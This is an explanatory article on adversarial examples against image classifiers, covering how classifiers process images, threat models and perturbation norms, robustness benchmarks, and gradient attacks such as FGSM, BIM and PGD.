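# Adversarial examples against image classifiers and the software that generates them

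## How an image classifier decides, and two ways to mislead it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "goldfish" or "great white shark", usually from a fixed list. Phones, content filters and robots use these programs to sort the images they receive. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have produced adversarial examples against spam filters, malware detectors and neural networks of many designs. Attackers use them to get something past a filter or to trigger false alarms, and testers use them to learn whether an attacker could succeed. Software libraries, starting with CleverHans, now do much of the computing for both groups.

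Tests of this kind are easy to get wrong, and understanding most of the mistakes requires knowing how a classifier turns an image file into a label.

### From a file to a decision

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale picture, each number runs from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook that an AI model largely drafted, describes two mistakes that can occur when software handles these numbers. OpenCV, a common library for loading images, puts the blue grid first, while most other Python software expects red first, so a script that doesn't reorder the grids can give the classifier a picture with red and blue swapped. Numbers stored in 8 bits also wrap round when they exceed 255, so adding 80 to a pixel of 220 with plain array arithmetic gives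 44, a dark pixel where a white one should be. Either mistake can change the classifier's decision by itself, and a tester who misses it will attribute the change to the attack being tested.

The classifier seldom receives the grid as the file stores it. One example is ResNet-50, a widely used network of 50 layers that many people run through the open-source library PyTorch. PyTorch's documentation describes how the software prepares a picture for one published set of the network's weights. The software resizes the picture to 256 pixels along its shorter side and keeps only the central square of 224 by 224 pixels. It rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts a fixed mean for each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For red, the mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so full red goes in as 2.25 and no red as −2.12. The network receives 224 × 224 × 3 =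 150,528 numbers.

Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, introduces the next step with a smaller picture. Its 32 × 32 pixels in three colours make 3,072 numbers, and a function of those numbers and a set of weights gives 10 class scores. In the simplest version, a linear classifier, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network runs many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between layers. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights and ends in 1,000 scores, one for each category in ImageNet-1K, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the same pixel values give the same scores.

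These raw scores are called logits, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest one. Many programs also convert logits into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Krishna and Pratt (2026), in lecture slides for a University of Washington course, work through an example with a picture of a cat and three classes. The logits are 3.2 for the cat and 5.1 and −1.7 for the two wrong classes. Exponentiation gives 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and division gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier chooses a wrong class with a probability of 0.87. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the logits and the probabilities always give the same decision.

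Image classifiers conventionally choose from a fixed list of classes, but Krishna (2026) notes in an earlier lecture that they can now handle an open-ended set of categories. Once someone has chosen the labels to compare, the classifier still picks the one with the highest score.

Each possible input is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in the input. The classifier assigns a class to every point, which divides the space into one region per class, though a region may consist of many separate pieces. A decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest logit. Crossing the boundary between "tench" and "goldfish" changes the label, and it may take only a tiny change to the image. A detector with two classes, such as harmless and malicious, needs only one score, and its boundary lies where that score crosses a threshold.

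### Loss and gradient

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the scores are. For classifiers, this is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For the cat above, it is −ln 0.13, or about 2.04. If the classifier had given the cat a probability of 0.87, the loss would have been 0.14. Cross-entropy changes with even a small change in this probability. Lecture slides from UC Berkeley show why the number of mistakes doesn't work as a training loss. It stays constant while the probabilities shift, then jumps when the decision flips, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

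The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes when each adjustable quantity changes slightly. Training software uses the gradient to adjust the weights in the direction that lowers the loss while keeping the pictures fixed, whereas an attack uses it to adjust the pixels while keeping the weights fixed.

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, write the loss on an altered image as *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*). Here *x* is the original image as a list of values between 0 and 1, *δ* is the perturbation (the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered and original images), *y* is the true label and *θ* is the set of weights. Training changes *θ*, while an attack changes *δ* to raise the cross-entropy for the true label or lower it for a label the attacker chooses. Backpropagation, a backward calculation through the layers, gives the slopes for both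 *θ* and *δ*, so anyone who can train a network already has most of what an attack requires.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the pixel gradient, the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, to map where in a picture the object lies. Its reasoning was that pixels with large values need the least change to affect the score most, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. An attacker can use the same map to choose which pixels to change.

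A gradient describes how a classifier's scores change near a single image. In a linear classifier, the gradient is just the weights, so it is the same for every image. In a deep network, it varies from image to image and can be close to zero even when a decision boundary is nearby. If an attack finds no gradient to follow, the classifier may be robust, or its scores may just be flat around that image.

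### Changing a decision and matching one

There are two ways to mislead a classifier. The first, changing a decision, means getting different decisions for two files that look alike. Somebody who wants a banned picture to pass a filter needs this method. The second is matching a decision, in which two files look different but receive the same decision. This is needed to set the filter off with a picture of a garden.

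Both tasks are trivial without added conditions. When the task is to change a decision, the altered image must resemble the original, since any useful classifier gives different labels to a panda and a bus. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) observes that the phenomenon may sound trivial if the altered input does not resemble the original. The interesting cases are pairs so similar that a person takes them for the same picture. The required similarity has to be stated as a limit on the size of the perturbation.

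Getting the same decision for two files is an even weaker result. A classifier with 1,000 classes can give only 1,000 different decisions, so at least two of any 1,001 different files must share one, however good the classifier is and without anyone having to compute anything. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, a report by security researchers on scanning people's devices, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) call it easy to create two files with the same decision. Taken literally, their claim requires only such a pair.

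The actual ratio is far larger than 1,001 to 1,000. An 8-bit colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels can take 256 to the power of 150,528 forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits, and all of them have to fit into 1,000 regions. Different photographs can also produce identical logits. ResNet-50's preparation step discards the edges of the picture, which make up about 23% of the area of a square photograph, so two photographs with the same centre and entirely different edges can produce exactly the same 1,000 logits.

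Almost any photograph of a goldfish will make a classifier answer "goldfish", so getting it to give a chosen label is not enough to count as an attack. A wrong label is not enough either, because classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. PyTorch reports an accuracy of 80.858% on ImageNet-1K for ResNet-50 with a newer set of weights, which means that nearly one in five test pictures gets a wrong label.

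The task becomes hard when both the starting file and the target label are fixed and the altered file must still look like the original. For example, someone might have to alter a photograph of a garden so that the classifier labels it "goldfish" but a person still sees the garden. Counting guarantees that some pair of files gets the same label, but it doesn't show that a particular pair does, or that any file labeled "goldfish" is close to the garden photograph. Whether one is close has to be tested by experiment.

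*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes images that people cannot recognise as anything but that networks assign to a chosen class with 99.99% confidence. Its example is white noise that a network labels a lion. The researchers could choose the class, but they did not need the image to look like any particular thing. The result is strong evidence that softmax probabilities are unreliable for images far from ordinary photographs. It does not show that a given harmless file can be made to receive a given label.

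When all the conditions are met, the same altered image can solve both tasks, and which kind of failure it counts as depends on the picture it is compared with. The altered garden looks like the original garden but gets a different decision, so it changes a decision. It also matches a decision, because it gets the same one as a real goldfish while looking unlike it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) formalise this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, writing *D*(*x*) for the classifier's decision and *o*(*x*) for the judgement of an "oracle", in practice a person. Only *D* changes between the original garden and the altered one, whereas only *o* changes between the goldfish and the altered garden.

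The two descriptions still point to different faults. A classifier is too sensitive if its decision flips under changes that no person would care about, and too invariant, in Jacobsen and colleagues' term, if its output stays the same while the content of the picture changes completely. Invariance can extend beyond the label, so they distinguish files that share a decision from files that share all their logits and files that share the activations of some inner layer. Equal logits guarantee the same decision, but two files can get the same decision with quite different logits. Using a network of their own design, about as accurate as common models, they constructed pictures of visibly different things that all produced exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes. They came close to the same effect on an ordinary ResNet-152. A tester who hears that two files "match" should therefore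 ask whether the files share a decision, logits or inner activations.

### Spam, handwritten digits and an ostrich

Attacks on classifiers began with text. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's (2017) history of the field, dates the earliest work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past a linear filter. Such a filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. The spammer misspells "bad" words, common in spam, and adds "good" words, common in legitimate mail, starting with the words that carry the largest weights so that the message stays readable. Like attacks that alter pixels, this changes the classifier's decision while limiting the change to the input. A year later, spammers started putting their text inside attached images. When filters began to extract the text, spammers covered it with random noise.

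Linear filters were plainly weak, and by the early 2010s researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would do better. In a 2013 paper on detecting malicious PDF files, quoted by Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov reported that the most aggressive evasion they could think of succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious files against a non-linear detector. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was little evidence of how a better attack would do.

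*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that uses the gradient of the classifier's score to decide what to change. This works for any classifier whose score varies smoothly with its input. The main target was PDF malware detection. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. A linear detector almost always classified the malicious files as legitimate after 5 to 10 additions. A non-linear support vector machine, a type of classifier then in wide use, took somewhat more additions to fool. Neural networks seemed much more robust at first, because their score was nearly flat over large areas and the attack stalled. The attack worked on them too when Biggio and colleagues added a term that moved the file towards regions with many legitimate examples.

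The same paper includes a small demonstration on handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, which are greyscale images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Biggio and colleagues altered a "3" until the classifier took it for a "7", capping the total change at 5,000 grey levels, or a little over 6 per pixel on average. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7. The 2013 paper states that the digit classifier was linear, although *Wild Patterns* later described this as the first demonstration on MNIST against non-linear algorithms. The 2013 paper's non-linear results are for PDF files.

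In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported the finding that made the subject famous. They altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, the network that had set off the boom in deep learning a year earlier, labelled every one of them "ostrich". The altered pictures are hard to tell from the originals by eye. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit file. They chose the pictures they printed at random and report that, for every network they studied, they found such an alteration for every image they tried. These results show that, at least for these networks, the region for a wrong class comes very near the original image, which counting alone could not establish.

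Their comparison with random noise is perhaps more telling. For one small network trained on MNIST, crafted perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. In another trial, noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. A classifier can therefore handle heavy random noise and still have no resistance to an attack.

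Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered a simpler explanation, that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and no value may change by more than one step of 1/255. Moving every value one step in the direction that raises the score adds 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. That is about three times the gap of 1.9 between the two leading logits in the cat example. If each value moves one step up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical total is about 0.015, smaller by a factor of 388, which is the square root of the number of pixel values. Real networks are not linear and their weights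 vary in size, so this calculation only illustrates the mechanism. But it does show that a classifier can be vulnerable without strange or highly non-linear behaviour, and it explains why random noise has so little effect.

The two groups of 2013 reached the same finding while pursuing different goals. Biggio and colleagues were working on security, where researchers assume an opponent from the start. According to *Wild Patterns*, Szegedy's group wanted to see what features a network had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's decision, expecting the background or the object's shape to change visibly, but almost nothing visible changed. Many later researchers followed them in looking for the smallest possible perturbation. Biggio and Roli consider that a mistake when the purpose is to assess security, because an attacker who may change a file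 by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the decision boundary and will use the whole allowance to make the classifier as confident as possible in its wrong decision.

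## Setting the terms of a test: goal, access and size of change

Biggio and Roli assume that an attacker will change an image as much as the test allows, so the tester has to state that limit. Before any attack, the tester also has to decide which wrong decisions count as a success and how much of the classifier the attacker can see. Security researchers call these assumptions, taken together, a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness made without one is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

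### Which wrong decisions count

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines these goals, in slightly different notation, as *C*(*x*′) ≠ *y* and *C*(*x*′) = *t*, where *C*(*x*′) is the decision on the altered image, *y* is the true label and *t* is the chosen one. ImageNet-1K has 1,000 labels, so 999 satisfy the first condition and one satisfies the second. An untargeted success can therefore be a mild error, such as mistaking one breed of terrier for another. In a two-class detector the goals coincide, but the direction of the error may still matter. A malware author wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and may have no use for the opposite mistake.

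Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal can't be harder. An untargeted search usually lowers the score of the correct class, while a targeted search raises the score of one other class. Carlini and colleagues note that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes works better, so testers use targeted searches even for untargeted goals. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes and accept any wrong label that results. A test described as using "targeted attacks" may therefore not have required the image to reach the chosen label.

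### What the attacker sees

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and gradients and knows about any defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits images and sees either the scores or only the label, often with a cap on the number of queries. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all must attack a substitute model and hope that the adversarial examples transfer to the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) calls an attacker with no knowledge and no direct access "no-box", and uses "grey-box" for cases between full knowledge and none. In *Deep Latent Defence* (2019), however, a grey-box attacker is most commonly one who doesn't know that a defence is in place. Since "grey-box" has no settled meaning, a test report should list what the attacker knew and could access.

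White-box tests are the usual choice because they allow the strongest attacks and so measure robustness most accurately. A classifier that withstands every white-box attack at a given budget also withstands every black-box attack at that budget, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography, holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues cite it in answer to developers who object that outsiders will never see the weights. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet this standard, but a single fixed random vector added to the classifier's output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

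To find out what an outsider could do to a particular online filter, a tester should run a black-box test with that filter's real query limits. A white-box test of the same filter estimates how vulnerable it could become if the weights leaked or outsiders' methods improved.

### How much may change

Most tests limit the perturbation with a norm, which measures the size of a list of values as a single number. Four norms are in common use, and they permit very different changes.

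| Norm | How to compute it from the perturbation | What a small limit permits |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Count the values that changed | A few changes of any size |
| ℓ1 | Add up the absolute changes | A few large changes or many tiny ones |
| ℓ2 | Square the changes, add them up, take the square root | Many small changes or a few moderate ones |
| ℓ∞ | Take the largest absolute change | A slight change to every value |

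Suppose an attacker changes just two colour values in an image, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ0 norm is 2, the ℓ1 norm 0.7, the ℓ2 norm 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm 0.4. (Some researchers count pixels for ℓ0 and others count values. A colour pixel has three values, so the same ℓ0 budget can differ by a factor of three.)

Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Scionis and colleagues list the usual budgets for CIFAR-10 as 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, and those for ImageNet, in the same order, as 40, 3.0 and 4/255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each colour value in an 8-bit image change by up to eight of its 255 steps.

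These budgets aren't equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each changes by 8/255, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74, about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its ℓ1 length is 96, eight times the usual ℓ1 budget. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of √150,528 × 4/255, or 6.09, about twice the ℓ2 budget of 3.0. But the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 allows a single value to change by 0.5, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. Each budget includes perturbations that the other excludes, so a classifier can do well under one and badly under the other.

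An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the limits of that claim. If a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 disproves the claim only if its ℓ2 norm is also within 1.5. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside the claimed limit useful, since it may show that the defence has little practical value, but they do not count it as a break.

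The meaning of a budget also depends on the scale of the pixel values. The figures above are for values between 0 and 1, before the classifier's preparation step subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. If a script applies 4/255 after that step, the change to the original picture's red values is only 0.229 times as large, which is less than 1/255, and the classifier will look far more robust than it is.

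A budget can also be too large for a useful test. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can beat random guessing. The largest useful budget is below 0.5 and depends on the pictures. Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

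### Two forms of one problem

An attacker wants a wrong decision and a small change, and the two pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a comparison of 102 attack implementations, sort attacks by which of the two they hold fixed. With *L* for the loss, *δ* for the perturbation and ε for the budget, the two problems are:

- **Fixed-budget:** maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ ε.
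- **Minimum-norm:** minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to the decision on *x* + *δ* being wrong.

In both fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, every value of the altered image must stay between 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues used a fixed-budget attack to alter their digit, capping the change at 5,000 grey levels. PGD, a widely used gradient method, is also a fixed-budget attack. Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack to produce their images misclassified as ostriches.

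A solution to either problem helps with the other. If a minimum-norm attack finds a successful perturbation of size 0.4, that perturbation also succeeds at every budget of 0.4 or more. Using a fixed-budget attack to search for the minimum norm takes several runs. Cinà and colleagues start an ℓ∞ attack at a budget of 1/255 and double the budget after a failure or halve it after a success. Once they have one budget at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds, they keep testing the midpoint. If the attack fails at 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, the next run uses 3/255. They allow ten such runs within a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network. Under ℓ∞, a fixed-budget attack converted this way ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ahead of attacks designed to find minimum norms.

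### Measures and curves

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. This figure and the attack success rate often don't add up to 100%. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 450 of those. Robust accuracy is 45%. The success rate is 50% if the tester counts only the 900 images, and 55% if the tester also counts the 100 that were wrong from the start, as *AttackBench* does. In a targeted attack the sum can be lower still, because an image that gets a wrong label other than the chosen one lowers robust accuracy without counting as a success.

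Both figures depend on the attack as well as the classifier. The smallest perturbation that an attack finds may be larger than the smallest one that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value for the images tested.

For minimum-norm attacks, researchers often report the median perturbation, the size at which half of the attacks succeed. Two classifiers can have the same median but differ in robustness at other sizes. For example, if the smallest successful perturbations for five images are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 3 against classifier A, and 0.4, 0.45, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 against classifier B, both medians are 0.5. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, A resists the attack on 60% of the images and B on all of them. At a budget of 1, A resists it on 40% and B on none.

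A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows how a classifier performs across a range of budgets. It starts at the ordinary accuracy, where ε is zero, and falls as the budget grows. A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve from one run per image, since the tester only has to count how many of the distances it finds exceed each ε. Curves also help readers compare papers. Cinà and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that some papers report success at one budget and others report the median perturbation, so readers can't compare their results.

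Real classifiers also change order, as A and B did. Scionis and colleagues tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at varying ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places, although only one pair swapped order at an ε above the usual one. Rankings at a single ε, such as those of the public leaderboard *RobustBench* (2020), therefore depend partly on the conventional choice of ε.

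One alternative is to rank models by the area under the curve. Each model's score is its area divided by the area under an ideal curve, which uses, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. This removes the choice of ε, but the score changes with the pool and includes robustness at budgets that may not matter to the tester. Someone with a particular attacker in mind still needs to look at the part of the curve that attacker can reach.

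### The dispute over small norms

A norm is meant to approximate what a person would notice, but it does so badly. Suppose a 32 × 32 picture with a black left half and a white right half is shifted sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but a column of 32 pixels has gone from one extreme to the other. With three colour channels, that changes 96 values by 1, for an ℓ2 length of 9.8, about twenty times the usual budget. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see while the norm stays small. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, state that these norms do not correlate with human judgement, and they collected human ratings of adversarial images to test fifteen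 possible replacements.

One alternative to measuring pixel differences is LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations two images produce inside a neural network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS to limit how much an attack can change an image. LPIPS matches human perception more closely than pixel differences do, but it is itself computed with a neural network.

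In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that visibility is what limits real attackers, so a better measure of it would not answer their objection. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping and borders. A spammer can draw an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face can present anything. In the often-cited example of a stop sign with a subtle pattern that fools a self-driving car, the attacker could simply knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be indistinguishable and found no compelling case. They also question whether robustness to small changes is worthwhile if it makes a classifier worse on ordinary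 stop signs.

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits don't match real threats well. They defend them as precise enough to test against, and argue that a classifier which fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. This argument is convincing where the real attacker can do everything the norm allows and more. Someone pirating a boxing broadcast, for example, controls every pixel and could add a faint perturbation as easily as a border. The argument is weaker where the attacker has to print the image and hold it up to a camera, which may destroy changes of a few intensity steps per pixel. It also applies only to classifiers that fail. One that passes at 8/255 has met a minimum requirement, but the tester still doesn't know how it handles cropped images.

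### Several kinds of change, and random ones

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured how far robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. It tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The types included ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, colour shifts, small spatial distortions and changes limited by LPIPS. Because some attacks are too strong for any model, it reported each model's robust accuracy as a percentage of that of a network trained specifically against the same attack.

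The best average score was 67.76. The best worst-case score, which takes each model's result on its most damaging attack, was 3.30. Scores are ratios to the specialised network's accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, so a score of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Spatial distortions were generally the hardest to resist. Training on more norms helped less than one might expect. A model trained only on ℓ2 perturbations, with a million extra synthetic images, came second on average with 65.44, just behind one trained on all three norms, also with extra data.

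In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) evaluated CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard under several norms and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

A test can also leave out the attacker and measure how often a classifier stays correct under random changes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this probabilistic robustness and defines it, for one image, as the probability that the decision remains correct when the perturbation is drawn from a stated random distribution. The benchmark covers 229 models on seven datasets. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 97.64% under uniform noise of radius 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, but its accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The same architecture trained on PGD adversarial examples scored 99.63% under the noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack.

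Random trials are a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An attacker with access to the model's gradient can search for failures directly. Probabilistic robustness is a suitable measure for sensor noise or bad weather, where nobody chooses the perturbation.

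The noise scores need careful reading because they count only images that the model classified correctly without noise. The ordinary network got 94.85% of clean images right and the PGD-trained one 83.83%. Multiplying each network's noise score by its clean accuracy gives the share of all test images it classified correctly both before and after noise was added. With light noise, that share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the PGD-trained one. With noise of radius 0.12, the PGD-trained network does better, at about 80% against 45%.

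## Changing a decision when the gradients are available

White-box attacks build a perturbation from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. They differ in how far they move the image before computing a new gradient, which loss they are meant to increase, and how they keep the change small.

### One step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, computes the gradient once and spends the whole budget in a single step:

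*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*; *θ*))

Here ∇*L* is the pixel gradient, and sign replaces each slope with +1 or −1, so every value moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss on the true label. The software then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss on the chosen label and subtracts instead of adding.

The formula follows from treating the loss as a linear function of the pixel values. A perturbation *δ* then changes the loss by the sum, over all values, of the slope times the change in the value. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately, so the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. Even a value with a tiny slope moves by the full ε, because moving it doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

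The straight-line approximation is exact for a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. At ε = 8/255, changing one value can move the score by up to 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063. FGSM changes all 3,072 values so that they move the score in the same direction, for a total of about 1.93. If the signs of the changes are random, the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.00063, or about 0.035. FGSM would therefore change the label of a picture whose score is 1.5 on the correct side of the boundary, while random noise would have to move the score about 43 times as far as it typically does.

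In general, FGSM moves a linear score by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many inputs there are. If the picture doubled in width and height and the weights kept their average size, FGSM would move the score by 7.7, and a perturbation with random signs would move it by 0.07. However, a classifier trained on larger pictures may well learn smaller weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested FGSM on a real linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

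The paper's larger claim is that a perturbation computed for a linear model should also damage a deep network, because deep networks are built from nearly linear components. Designers choose these components because they are easier to train. The claim held in a test at the same budget, where a type of deep network called maxout misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

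### Many small steps

If deep networks were truly linear, there would be no reason to compute the gradient a second time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did so anyway. Their basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM with a small step α and clips after every step:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*; *θ*)))

The clipping puts every value back within ε of its original value and within the valid range. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, it stays between 92 and 108, however many steps the attack takes. Kurakin and colleagues moved each value by 1 per step and ran slightly more steps than a value needs to reach the edge of its interval, so for an ε of 8 they ran 10 steps.

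Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same algorithm as BIM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. That paper's version starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the original picture, so a tester can run it from several starting points and keep the best result. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under ℓ∞, this is the same as BIM's clipping. Under ℓ2, the attack shrinks the whole perturbation to fit the budget, so with a budget of 0.5, it multiplies a perturbation of length 0.8 by 0.625. Each ℓ2 step also uses the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's sign.

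A tester has to choose the step size and the number of steps together. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 are enough to reach the limit and then change direction, but ten steps of 0.5/255 can move a pixel at most 5/255 from its original value. The attack then can't use the full budget, and the classifier will look more robust than it is.

To see whether PGD was missing better solutions, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but their final losses were all close together, with no outliers. The researchers concluded that an attack which uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. The experiment does not rule out higher losses that PGD consistently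 misses, and a later algorithm found higher losses on the same group's models.

### How linear is a deep network?

Several results bear on the linear argument, and they don't all point the same way.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation pictures. FGSM halved its accuracy even at an ε of 2 out of 255. Accuracy stayed at about that level until ε reached 32, and it approached zero only at 128, where people can no longer recognise the pictures either. If the classifier were linear, raising ε from 2 to 32 would have moved the score sixteen times as far, so accuracy should have kept falling. BIM produced better adversarial examples than FGSM at every ε below 48.

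The gap is much wider for targeted attacks. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tested both methods on 1,000 pictures that Inception v3 had classified correctly, searching for the smallest ε that worked on each. FGSM, which uses a single gradient, produced some wrong label for every picture, at an average ε of 0.004, or about one step of 1/255. When the target label was chosen at random, FGSM had a working ε for only 2% of the pictures, while the iterated version had one for 99%.

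In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the assumption that a network is nearly linear between a picture and its FGSM version. Many networks use a component called a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions and bends at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every border on the straight line between two images. The line from a picture to its FGSM version crossed many borders, though it would have crossed none if both images lay in the same region. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many borders per unit of length as a line in a random direction. Because a network could still be nearly linear if its slopes barely changed from region to region, they also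 compared gradients. On average, the gradient at the original picture differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250%.

They consider the assumption falsified, and taken literally, it is. Mądry and colleagues found another counterexample, adversarial perturbations that run against the gradient at the original picture. In a linear classifier, such perturbations could only lower the loss.

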